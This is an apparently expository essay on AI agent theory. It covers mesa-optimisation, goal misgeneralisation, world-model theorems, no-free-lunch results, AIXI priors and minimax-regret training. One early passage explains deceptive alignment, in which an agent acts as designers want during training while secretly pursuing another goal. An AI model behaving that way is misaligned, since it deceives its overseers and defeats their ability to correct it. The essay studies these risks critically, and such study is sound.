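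None of the three lever programs is an optimiser in this sense, because each just applies a fixed rule. An engineer could write a fourth that lists the possible plans, predicts the reward from each in both worlds and chooses the best. It would also score 99.7, so we can't infer from a perfect score whether a program contains a goal.

Hubinger and colleagues expected training to produce optimisers more readily when environments are diverse. In their simple model, training has a budget of P units of effort, and the environment has N kinds of situation that each need a different response. Training spends f(x) of the budget on building a program that can do x units of searching whenever it runs, and divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets a total of

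$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². The best x is 1 with two kinds of situation and 5 with ten. With twenty or more, training should spend its whole budget on the ability to search. More kinds of situation favour search because stored responses have to cover all of them in advance, while a search only has to deal with the one at hand.

The choice between equally good programs also depends on whether storage space or running time is scarcer. A short program that can find its way through any maze may take less space than a list of turns for one complicated maze. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected a preference for short programs to favour optimisers, and a preference for fast ones to favour stored rules. A designer who breaks ties between programs by how much computation they use may unknowingly decide whether the robot will contain a goal.

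If a trained agent does have a goal of its own, it may not be possible to tell from the score what that goal is. In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and all the doors in the training mazes are red. An agent looking for anything red would do equally well. In another, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent whose goal is light and one whose goal is pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can. The ten-second delay is evidence that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects agents by their behaviour, and these two behave the same way. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about an agent capable enough to behave as its designers wanted during training while pursuing a different goal, which they called deceptive alignment.

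Much of this argument is open to doubt. They themselves admitted that no general and precise definition of an optimiser existed, that their model made questionable assumptions, and that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing a coherent goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without being a mesa-optimiser, and they do not claim that their own agents were. Those agents pursued the wrong goal either way, so engineers need not settle whether an agent is a mesa-optimiser before worrying about where it will be deployed.

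We can't predict which goal an agent will learn by counting the goals that fit its training data, because training doesn't draw from them at random. This is a further weakness in the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that far more wrong goals than right ones fit the data, so most optimisers that do well in training will have a wrong one. The CoinRun agents all learned to move right, whatever their seed, although countless other goals would have earned the same reward. To predict what a trained agent will pursue, we need to know which goals its training method favours.

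## What good average performance forces an agent to know

The switching, committing and tallying programs all score 99.7, although they store different things. After the first pull, each has a record of which lever pays, and no program can score well on the two levers without one.

Suppose that before some pull, a program's memory, including the reward it has just received, has the same probability distribution in both worlds. The program then pulls A with the same probability q in both and earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average, which is at most 0.7. If this holds for all 100 pulls, the program scores at most 70. To score higher, its memory must have a different distribution in each world before at least one pull.

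The program's score also sets a minimum on how much the memory distributions must differ. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the distance between the memory distributions before a pull is d, the program earns at most 0.7 + 0.3d on that pull. The distance is zero before the first pull, so if the program scores 95, the distance must average at least 0.84 over the other 99.

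Researchers have proved similar results for much larger problems, and these bear on an old dispute about whether a robot needs a model of its world. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by responding to it directly. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned an accurate predictive model, even if no one built one in.

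### The good-regulator theorem and its critics

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues object that it proves much less than its title suggests. The theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. This policy is then interpreted as a model because it assigns an action to each state of the system.

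But the policy may assign the same action to every state. A heater that always runs at its lowest setting might keep a room at a steady temperature and would then count as a model of the room, even though it responds to nothing in it. John Wentworth discussed this weakness in 2021. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) guards against a similar problem when testing agents. If one answer is nearly always right, an agent that always gives it will do well even if it can't tell any two situations apart.

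Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it had beliefs and maximised expected utility. But these beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues note that we may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. They wanted a theorem that would let us draw conclusions about an agent's actual environment from its success.

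### Asking a robot which outcome is likelier

The theorem concerns many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is given a goal rather than a reward function, and its goal-conditioned policy maps that goal and its history to its next action.

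In a simple goal, the agent must reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence, so cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger has depth 3.

An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal of depth up to n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would achieve a goal 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

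Suppose we want to find the probability p that a worn switch starts the kettle, using only the robot's choices. We give it an either-or goal. It can raise its left arm and then have the kettle start at most k times in ten presses, or raise its right arm and then have the kettle start more than k times. Raising an arm commits the robot to one of the two alternatives and does nothing else. The robot has unlimited time to return to the switch between presses, so its best chance of success depends only on p and k. For p = 0.3, the chances are as follows:

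| k | At most k starts (left arm) | More than k starts (right arm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 |

An optimal robot raises its right arm when k is 2 or less and its left arm when k is 3 or more. It switches arms at the median number of starts in ten presses, which is always within one of the average, 10p. Dividing this switching point, 3, by ten gives an estimate of 0.3 for p.

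A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 may raise its left arm at k = 2, because 0.383 is more than 60% of 0.617. In the other three rows, the difference is too large for it to choose the less likely alternative. We would therefore estimate p as either 0.2 or 0.3.

More presses give a better estimate. Each press adds two simple goals to the sequence, so N presses require a depth of 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any such probability p, the estimate $\hat{p}$ satisfies

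$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1} \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

For p = 0.3, a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 0.1, the right-hand side is the square root of 0.42/180, or about 0.048. So 100 presses give an estimate between about 0.25 and 0.35. With a depth of 801, the maximum error halves to 0.024. A robot with a failure rate of 0.9 could be off by up to 0.145 at a depth of 201, but if its failure rate stays the same up to a depth of 1,801, the maximum error returns to 0.048.

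The bound is less informative for rare events. If the switch works once in a thousand presses, the bound at a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.0033, more than three times the true probability, so the robot may behave as if the switch never works.

By repeating these queries for every state, action and outcome, we could build a simulator of the whole environment from the policy alone. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a capable general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. When nobody can learn such a model in advance, they expect the agent to need some learning while it operates. This probably applies to a robot sent to an unknown house.

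An experiment also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still worked, with the average error at a depth of 50 falling from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. However, these agents were built to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the queries can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether agents built without an explicit model acquire one.

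### What short-term goals leave hidden

The theorem requires goals that take several steps. Suppose a robot is optimal only for goals about the next state, and it presses the left of two switches to start the kettle. We learn that the left switch is at least as likely to work as the right one, but both might work 1% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices alone cannot bound even a single transition probability. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

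Even one press after the arm gesture reveals more, because the robot has to bet for or against the same event, and its choice shows whether p is above or below one half.

An agent with one long-term goal must contain some information about its environment, but perhaps not much. Harwood, Faustino and Altair studied this case in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026). Nayebi cites the paper among recent work on fully observed environments. Information here means mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another.

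We can calculate it for an environment with 20 states and five actions. A computer draws the transition probabilities for each state and action independently from the same continuous distribution. Some states give more reward than others, and the agent has the policy with the highest long-run reward. There are $5^{20}$ deterministic policies that choose one action for each state. Before the draw nothing distinguishes the actions, so each policy is equally likely to turn out best. Learning which one is best therefore gives

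$$20 \log_2 5 \approx 46.4 \text{ bits}$$

of information about the environment. But the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so this is only about a fortieth of a bit for each. In this calculation the agent also gets a new policy for each environment, whereas the robot factory has to choose one policy for all of them.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026) dropped both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, which also concerns many goals in one environment.

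If the robot can choose randomly, its failure rate has to be below one half to guarantee that its choices contain information about p. The two alternatives in the kettle query have chances that add up to 1, so a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose an arm succeeds half the time if it then acts as well as possible. That is at least half of the best possible chance for every k, yet its choices contain no information about p. If the failure rate is below one half, the robot has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the gap between their chances is large enough. Random choices also increase the maximum error in the estimate of p, for example from 0.048 to about 0.074 with 100 presses, p = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1.

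Cifuentes also simplified the goals. A huge number of possible sequences of starts and failures satisfy "at most k starts in 100 presses". His version offers only two sequences, such as one start or three failures in a row. If p is 0.3, an optimal robot prefers three failures (probability 0.343) to one start, and one start to four failures (probability 0.240). These two preferences alone place p between about 0.276 and 0.318. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error also shrinks faster with depth than in the original theorem.

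The extension to hidden states applies even to a robot whose sensors show the same thing in every state. The robot needs to know p only to choose an arm. It can then move at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually press the switch often enough. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

The theorem holds because the goals refer to the true states of the environment. Cifuentes points out that if they referred only to what the robot observes, a robot with useless sensors could be optimal without any information about the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about a household robot that has limited time to make tea.

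### When only the average has to be good

Nayebi comes closer to the factory's objective by assuming only low average regret over a distribution of tests. Regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. His first theorem returns to a single, fully observed environment and uses the same kind of either-or goals. His bound on the average error in the recovered probabilities shrinks as the goals get longer, but it never falls below an amount that depends on the average regret. An agent with low average regret can still be completely wrong about a few transitions.

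For environments with hidden states, Nayebi has the agent bet on what it will observe. For example, the agent might bet yes or no on whether a drawer contains a whisk before the drawer is opened. If the probability of a whisk is 0.75, betting yes wins 75% of the time and betting no wins 25%, so the wrong bet loses two thirds of the best success rate. If half of all bets are at least this one-sided and the average regret is 0.02, the agent can choose the wrong side on at most 6% of those one-sided bets.

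Such bets show only which side the agent thinks more likely, since it bets yes whether it puts the chance of a whisk at 60% or 90%. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the whisk and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the whisk to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% lottery must put the chance between 70% and 80%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, the root-mean-square error in the recovered probabilities is at most about 0.11.

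To keep regret low, an agent's memory must also distinguish between histories that call for different bets. Suppose two robots see the same closed drawer. Given one robot's history, the chance that the drawer holds a whisk is 0.75, and given the other's, it is 0.25. If both histories leave the robots in the same memory state, they must bet the same way, and their average regret is at least one third whichever bet they make. If cases like this make up 30% of the test, the average regret can't fall below 0.1.

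This result applies directly to the robot factory, where the hidden state is the environment itself. Nayebi similarly concludes that, when tests mix several hidden "regimes", the agent's memory must distinguish between regimes whenever the difference reverses a confident bet. The tests determine what the agent has to remember, so if no test depends on where the whisk is, the agent can ignore its location without doing worse on them.

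Nayebi also proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must divide histories into the same groups, if neither makes any distinction that the tests don't require. Their memories then differ only in how they label the groups. The result doesn't cover the tallying program, because it stores more than the tests require.

### Many environments and no label

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues later explained why adapting to these changes takes more knowledge than achieving many goals in one environment. Suppose a lamp and a heater in a house always change together. To plan in that house, a robot only has to know how likely each combination of their states is. If someone rewires the house, the robot may also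 have to know whether the lamp controls the heater or the heater controls the lamp.

In that work, the agent knows which change has occurred. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has to work out from experience which environment it is in, like the robot in an unknown kitchen. They also give the agent many goals and assume that it is nearly optimal for every goal in every environment.

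Their main theorem concerns pairs of environments in which any nearly optimal agent is likely to reach the same state but must then act differently. On reaching that state, the agent's memory must have different distributions in the two environments. The total variation distance between them is at least

$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_1}\,\Delta} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_2}\,\Delta}$$

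Here ε is the largest amount by which the agent falls short of the best score in any environment, ρ is the minimum probability of reaching the shared state, and Δ is the minimum loss from a wrong action there. The agent reaches the state at step $t_1$ in one environment and $t_2$ in the other, and each further step multiplies a reward's weight by γ.

The factory's objective limits only the average shortfall, but because shortfalls are never negative, it also limits the shortfall in each house. If the average is at most 0.05 and a house has probability 0.5, the robot can fall short by at most 0.1 in that house. Suppose there are two equally likely houses, and after ten steps the robot reaches the same hallway in either one with probability at least 0.9. The kitchen is on the left in one house and on the right in the other, and a wrong turn loses 1 point. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99,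 the distance between the distributions of the robot's memory in the two houses must be at least 0.75.

We can infer much less from the same average when one house is unlikely. If the second house had probability 0.01, a robot that always turned left would lose only about 0.01 points on average and would not need to remember which house it was in. An agent also needs no such memory if some action works well in both houses. High expected performance requires an agent to distinguish between environments only when failing to do so would lower its probability-weighted average score by much.

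Yamin and colleagues add a second theorem, which shows when the agent's memory is enough to predict the immediate effects of its actions. It assumes much more than the first theorem, which derives a fact about memory from performance. For the second theorem, the memory must already be good enough to estimate the values of special "probe" goals, and those values are averages over the possible next states.

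### Why the information does not identify the algorithm

An agent doesn't necessarily plan with a model just because one can be recovered from its choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes the model, but not how the agent uses it. As with the tied lever programs, quite different programs could make the same choices.

Cifuentes uses two tests for prime numbers to suggest that randomness can let a procedure succeed while relying on a shallower understanding of the problem. The Miller–Rabin test uses random choices and well-known facts about modular arithmetic, while the AKS test uses no randomness and relies on deeper facts about polynomials.

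The two tests also illustrate the difference between information and algorithm. Running either one on every number up to a million would give us a list of the primes in that range. (Miller–Rabin can make mistakes, but repeating it makes them extremely unlikely.) A program that looked up each number in a stored table would give us the same list. All three programs contain this information in the sense of the theorems, but only the lookup program stores the list, and we couldn't tell from the answers alone which program we had used.

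Richens and colleagues infer that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a key reason for avoiding explicit models. The first claim holds only if "model-free" means lacking the information a model would contain. Model-free reinforcement learning improves a policy without building a separate model. The theorem doesn't rule out that this could produce a capable general agent, but it implies that the agent's policy would encode a model anyway. The theorem doesn't show whether engineers could produce such an agent more efficiently by building an explicit model.

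The queries can also miss knowledge that an agent has. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned an accurate model but plan badly with it, so that its choices don't reflect what it knows. Researchers may then find the model by examining the agent's internal activity.

An agent's choices also don't show where its information came from. An engineer may have measured the kettle switch and written the result into one robot's program, a training process may have found it in simulation for a second, and a third may have pressed the switch a hundred times after delivery. If all three robots now make the same choices, our queries will return the same estimate for each. To find out which of them can learn about a new switch, we would have to replace the old one and watch what they do.

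## Choosing the distribution and choosing the average

Learning helps in the two-lever example only because the paying lever stays the same from one pull to the next. Suppose instead that a fair coin flip before every pull determines which lever will pay. Whatever the agent has seen so far, its next pull pays with probability one half. Every program therefore scores 50 in 100 on average, whether it always pulls A, switches after failures or keeps a tally. Only P(w) has changed, but the objective no longer gives the engineers any reason to prefer one program to another.

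### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

We can treat each sequence of 100 coin tosses as a separate world, fixed in advance and hidden from the agent. There are $2^{100}$ such worlds, all equally likely. In the two where the same lever pays throughout, a program that changes levers only after a failure scores 100 and 99. In the two where the paying lever alternates, it scores 1 and 0. A program that changes levers only after a success scores 1 and 0 in the first pair of worlds and 100 and 99 in the second. Averaged over all the worlds, the two programs score the same.

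*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a general result of this kind for search. A search program repeatedly picks an untried point from a finite set and learns its value. Its performance can be any function of the values it has found. If every possible assignment of values to points counts equally, all search programs have the same average performance. Even when the aim is to find a high value, a program that always moves towards lower values does as well on average as one that moves towards higher values.

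Suppose a kitchen has three cupboards, each of which may or may not contain tea, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. A robot that opens two different cupboards finds tea with probability 3/4, whichever two it opens. Now suppose exactly one cupboard contains tea. If it is equally likely to be any of the three, the robot finds the tea with probability 2/3, again whichever two it opens. But if people never keep tea in the cupboard above the oven, and the other two are equally likely, a robot that opens those two always succeeds, while one that starts above the oven succeeds half the time.

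The last case differs because shuffling the cupboards' contents can turn a possible arrangement into one that is not possible. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search programs tie on a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the points of any problem in the set always gives a problem in the set. Of the 255 non-empty sets of arrangements for three cupboards, only 15 satisfy this condition. Igel and Toussaint report that such sets are a negligible share of all possible sets, and that problems of practical interest are unlikely to form one. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) reports that no such theorems hold for functions on the real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases.

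The theorems also leave out much of what a household robot does, because they count only points that the program has not tried before. Suppose a robot makes tea in the same kitchen every morning for a week, and the tea stays in one of three cupboards, each equally likely. A robot that remembers where it found the tea opens two cupboards on average on the first morning and one on each of the other six, for an average of eight over the week. A robot that forgets overnight averages 14. Memory saves six openings on average, even though no order of search is better than another on the first morning.

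### Who has to justify the distribution

Similar theorems apply to learning from examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use the example of someone who predicts each morning whether her oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 deterministic rules for predicting from past days. Every rule is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in the remaining one. If all histories are equally likely, every rule is right half the time on average.

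Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that adopting the uniform distribution over histories amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that distribution, the outcome for tomorrow's oatmeal is a fair coin toss, however many bowls came before. David Wolpert had argued that anyone who prefers a particular learning algorithm must justify a distribution that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has not justified the uniform distribution either. Wolpert had also shown that algorithms perform equally well on a uniform average over all possible distributions, but they point out that this choice of average needs justifying too.

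The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Wolpert says in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and doesn't advocate it. His main result is a probability-weighted sum over problems, like the factory's objective. It multiplies a program's chance of reaching a given performance on each problem by the probability of that problem, then adds the products. A program therefore does well only if it tends to perform well on the problems that are likely to occur. Knowing that the real distribution isn't uniform doesn't tell us which program suits it.

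Part of the distribution can be uniform without affecting which program ranks highest. Suppose there is a probability of 0.9 that a coin redraws the paying lever before each pull, and 0.1 that the same lever always pays, with A and B equally likely. The redrawn worlds add 45 points to every program's expected total, so the ranking depends only on the fixed worlds. Those add 5 points for the program that always pulls A and 9.95 for the program that switches after failures, giving totals of 50 and 54.95.

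Engineers often make such assumptions without writing them down. In cross-validation, they hold back part of their data and choose the method that best predicts that part. Wolpert compares this with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the method that predicts the held-back data worst. The two do equally well on new cases, on average, over a uniform distribution. Almost everyone would still choose cross-validation, and Wolpert thinks they are relying on a distribution that nobody has managed to express mathematically.

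Without assuming a uniform distribution, Sterkenburg and Grünwald still draw the weaker conclusion that no rule that takes only data as input does well in every situation where some rule does. Many standard algorithms also take a model, which specifies what kinds of pattern to look for, and we can ask whether the algorithm does as well as possible given that model. The factory's objective fits this description, with P(w) as the model. A program can be optimal for the distribution the engineers supplied, but the mathematics can't show that this distribution was the right one.

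Evidence from real data may help in choosing the distribution. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that data from very different fields tend to be simple, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. At most about one in 524,000 uniformly random strings of a given length has a description 20 or more bits shorter than itself, yet real datasets compress heavily. The researchers also turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images, and networks designed for photographs could still find patterns in them. Even language models with random weights assigned higher probability to simple sequences. This is good evidence that one learner can serve many fields, but it comes from prediction, and a preference for simplicity is much less reliable as a guide to action.

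### Every computable environment at once

A designer who doesn't want to choose among kitchens, factories and chessboards could include everything. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that scores a policy in every computable environment and gives simpler environments more weight. In one standard version it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V(\pi, \nu)$$

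where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment ν. This is the factory's objective with a particular choice of P(w). The policy with the highest score is AIXI, the ideal agent that takes no account of its own computation.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. For Kolmogorov complexity, K, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another. The choice of machine likewise changes the bound on the number of mistakes made in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

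In Leike and Hutter's first example, the agent has two actions and a lifetime of m steps. Every program for their machine begins with m bits, one for each step, and each bit determines whether the environment receives the agent's action or the other one. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so every policy has the same expected performance and is therefore optimal. The coin that redraws the paying lever has much the same effect, but here the effect comes from the choice of programming language. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and a longer lifetime requires a different machine.

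Their second example is more troubling. It starts with any computable policy, such as always pulling lever A, which is called the dogma. The designer mixes an ordinary universal prior, with relative weight ε, and a punishing environment, with relative weight 1. The punishing environment behaves the same way as the ordinary prior while the agent follows the dogma, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. Scores lie between 0 and 1.

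With ε = 0.05, the agent gives the punishing environment a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. Suppose A gives a reward a tenth of the time and the agent expects 0.1 from staying with it. Even if B would give a reward every time in the ordinary environment, the expected value of trying it is at most 1/21, or about 0.048, so the agent keeps pulling A. It never learns that B would go unpunished, because the punishing and ordinary environments predict the same observations as long as it pulls A. It abandons the dogma only if it comes to expect very little from following it.

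A bad prior is less dangerous in prediction, because a predictor sees what happens whatever it guessed and can correct the prior. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI does learn to predict how well its own policy will do, but that doesn't tell it what reward a different action would have brought.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence measure depends on the choice of machine. An AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another, and a policy that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if we choose the machine to suit it. Pareto optimality is a weaker standard, which requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They conclude that every policy meets this standard when the set includes all computable environments. If a rival does better in one environment, there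 is always another that rewards the original policy and punishes the rival at the point where their actions diverge.

Requiring short translations between each machine and an ordinary one would not rule out every strange machine. A machine with the dogmatic prior needs at most five extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine when ε is 0.05. Leike and Hutter note that the requirement also leaves us to choose the ordinary machine. Markus Müller earlier tried to derive a natural choice from how easily machines simulate one another, but failed because the stationary distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

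Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and in the long run it performs as well on average as the best policy from its current situation. But it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, where even the best policy gets little reward. If the punishing environment is real, the dogmatic agent is right to avoid the actions it punishes. We would want a household robot to be willing to check the second cupboard for tea but not to test whether a gas leak is dangerous. Both behaviours depend on the designer's choice of P(w).

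### Who can describe the world's kitchens?

Kaelbling's customer specifies the distribution when she orders the robots. This is realistic for car welding but much harder for kitchens. In her talk, Kaelbling asked how many degrees of freedom a cluttered kitchen has, meaning how many quantities it takes to describe its state. She said the question was not well formed, because one can always add detail, down to the number of lettuce leaves. Thirty yes-or-no facts already give more than a billion possible kitchens, so even a survey of a million homes would miss most combinations. Engineers have to assume some structure, for example that milk is usually in the fridge whatever the colour of the walls.

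Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe engineers who use what they know about physics, mathematics and psychology to design the program, without ever writing down a probability. Other engineers let a learning algorithm find the policy in a simulator that covers the possible worlds "in some sense". Somebody still has to choose the simulated environments, and every decision about how often a drawer sticks or a child walks in becomes part of P(w), the distribution over worlds.

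Small errors in P(w) have a limited effect on average performance. Let d be the total variation distance between the designer's distribution and the real one. If scores run from 0 to 100, no program's mean changes by more than 100d when we replace one distribution with the other. The real mean of the program that looked best to the designer is therefore at most 200d below that of the real best, or 10 points when d = 0.05. The bound covers only the mean over all homes, so a robot can satisfy it and still start fires in homes with gas cookers if the designer left those homes out.

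### When people respond to the program

The formula also assumes that P(w) stays the same whichever program the engineers choose. A world can include people who react to the robot by a fixed rule, but not people who choose their rule after learning how the program works.

Under any fixed distribution, randomising can't improve on the best deterministic program, because a random program's mean is an average of deterministic programs' means. This no longer holds if an opponent knows the agent's program and decides before every pull which lever will pay. If the program is deterministic, the opponent can predict each pull and make the other lever pay, so the program scores 0. A program that tosses a fair coin before each pull scores 50 on average.

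A milder version could occur without hostility. If delivery robots always stop for anyone who steps in front of them, pedestrians may learn to step out more often. The engineers can't estimate how often this will happen from footage recorded before the robots arrived. They would have to replace P(w) with P(w | π), a separate distribution for each program they consider, including programs that nobody has deployed. If other companies also choose their robots' programs in response, there is no fixed distribution to optimise against, and the engineers need game theory.

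### Mean, worst case and regret

Even with an agreed distribution, the designer has to decide how to combine the scores. When a coin toss decides which lever pays on each pull, all programs have the same mean score. But for every deterministic program, some sequence of tosses makes every pull fail. A program that chooses levers at random scores 50 on average whatever the sequence, so a designer who cares about the worst case will choose it. Wolpert and Macready noted that programs with equal averages can still differ when we compare them one problem at a time.

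Suppose there are two worlds with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The best attainable score is 100 in the first and 90 in the second. Program X scores 100 in the first and 0 in the second, while program Y scores 85 in both. X has the higher mean, 90 against 85, but its worst score is lower, 0 against 85.

We can also compare the programs by regret. X has a regret of 0 in the first world and 90 in the second, and Y has regrets of 15 and 5. The maximum regret is 90 for X and 15 for Y, so minimising maximum regret favours Y. Minimising average regret favours X, which averages 9 against Y's 14. Average regret always ranks programs in the same order as the mean score, because the best attainable scores don't depend on which program we choose.

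Kaelbling wanted something more risk-averse than the mean but less extreme than the worst case. One such measure is conditional value at risk, which at level α is the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes, counting only part of a world's probability where necessary. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of X's outcomes includes all of the second world and an equal amount of probability from the first, so X gets 50. For α of at least 0.1, X gets 100 − 10/α. Y always gets 85, so the designer should prefer Y if α is below two thirds and X if it is above.

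| Measure | X | Y | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 85 | X |
| Average of the worst 80% | 87.5 | 85 | X |
| Average of the worst 50% | 80 | 85 | Y |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0 | 85 | Y |
| Worst case | 0 | 85 | Y |
| Maximum regret | 90 | 15 | Y |

Because V(π, w) is already an average, applying any of these measures to it does not protect against accidents that happen at random within a world. A robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down any house it works in could have the same high V in every world. To capture that risk, the designer has to apply the measure to the results of individual lifetimes.

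Comparing programs by their worst-case score also has a defect that comparing them by maximum regret avoids. If one possible kitchen has no water, every program scores 0 there, so all programs have the same worst-case score. Every program's regret in that kitchen is also 0, so the kitchen doesn't affect their maximum regret.

Minimising maximum regret requires a list of possible worlds but not their probabilities, and the choice of list can decide the result. If we add a third world with a probability of one in a billion, where X scores the maximum of 100 and Y scores 0, Y's maximum regret rises to 100. X, whose maximum regret is 90, becomes the better program by this measure, though each program's mean score hardly changes. If the list includes every computable environment, the measure cannot rank deterministic programs, because they all have the largest possible maximum regret. For any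 first action, there is an environment that gives no reward ever again after that action and full reward after any other.

The minimax solution also has an implicit distribution over worlds. If the factory installs X in a randomly chosen tenth of the robots and Y in the rest, the expected regret is 13.5 in both worlds. This is lower than the maximum regret for either program alone, and no other proportion does better. An adversary trying to maximise regret would give the second world a probability of 0.15, at which X and Y both have a mean score of 85. So in this example, moving from the mean to minimax regret has much the same effect as raising the second world's probability from 10% to 15%.

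### Training against an adversary

In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called unsupervised environment design. An adversary chooses the training environments, or levels, to maximise the agent's regret. The agent trains on those levels, its weaknesses change, and the adversary chooses again. Because the adversary is rewarded for high regret rather than low scores, it gains nothing from impossible levels and has to find ones where the agent could do much better. Researchers at first valued the method mainly because it produces a sequence of increasingly difficult levels and makes agents more robust.

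Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed minimax regret as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Ignoring the true goal in rare levels hardly lowers the mean score, but under minimax regret the adversary that chooses the training levels can make those levels arbitrarily common. They proved that if a policy's maximum regret is within a margin ε of the lowest possible, its mean score after deployment is also within ε of the best, for any distribution over the same levels. If the adversary is imperfect, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's shortfall.

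This proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal in every level, but a household robot can't see this. In the original two-lever example, starting with A gives a regret of 1 when B is the paying lever. Choosing the first lever by a fair coin toss gives a regret of 0.5 in both worlds, which is the lowest maximum any program can have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their bound to cases where the agent can't see its level by adding this unavoidable regret.

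Unavoidable regret can also stop an agent from improving. Suppose every program has a regret of at least 30 in some kitchens because the tea is hard to find. In other kitchens, the robot's regret is 20 and could fall to 0. The adversary has no reason to present the second group. Reducing regret there would improve the mean but leave the maximum at 30, so it would not count as an improvement under minimax regret.

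In practice the adversary also has to find the levels where regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random sampling with two adversaries. Robust prioritised level replay samples levels from the ordinary training distribution and keeps those where the agent's estimated regret is highest. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps. In the maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, both adversaries succeeded when only 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while random sampling needed about 10%.

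They failed when levels with the cheese outside the corner became too rare for the adversary to find and keep. ACCEL could succeed even when the training distribution contained no such levels, but only if its changes could move the cheese out of the corner. Someone still has to make sure that the important levels can come up in training, as a designer does when writing down a distribution.

The adversary also needs the best attainable score in each level, or an estimate of it. In one set of experiments, an algorithm calculated this score for each maze. With these scores, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation in all three kinds of maze, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the true goal from the substitute. In another set, the adversary used the agent's highest score so far in a level as the estimate.

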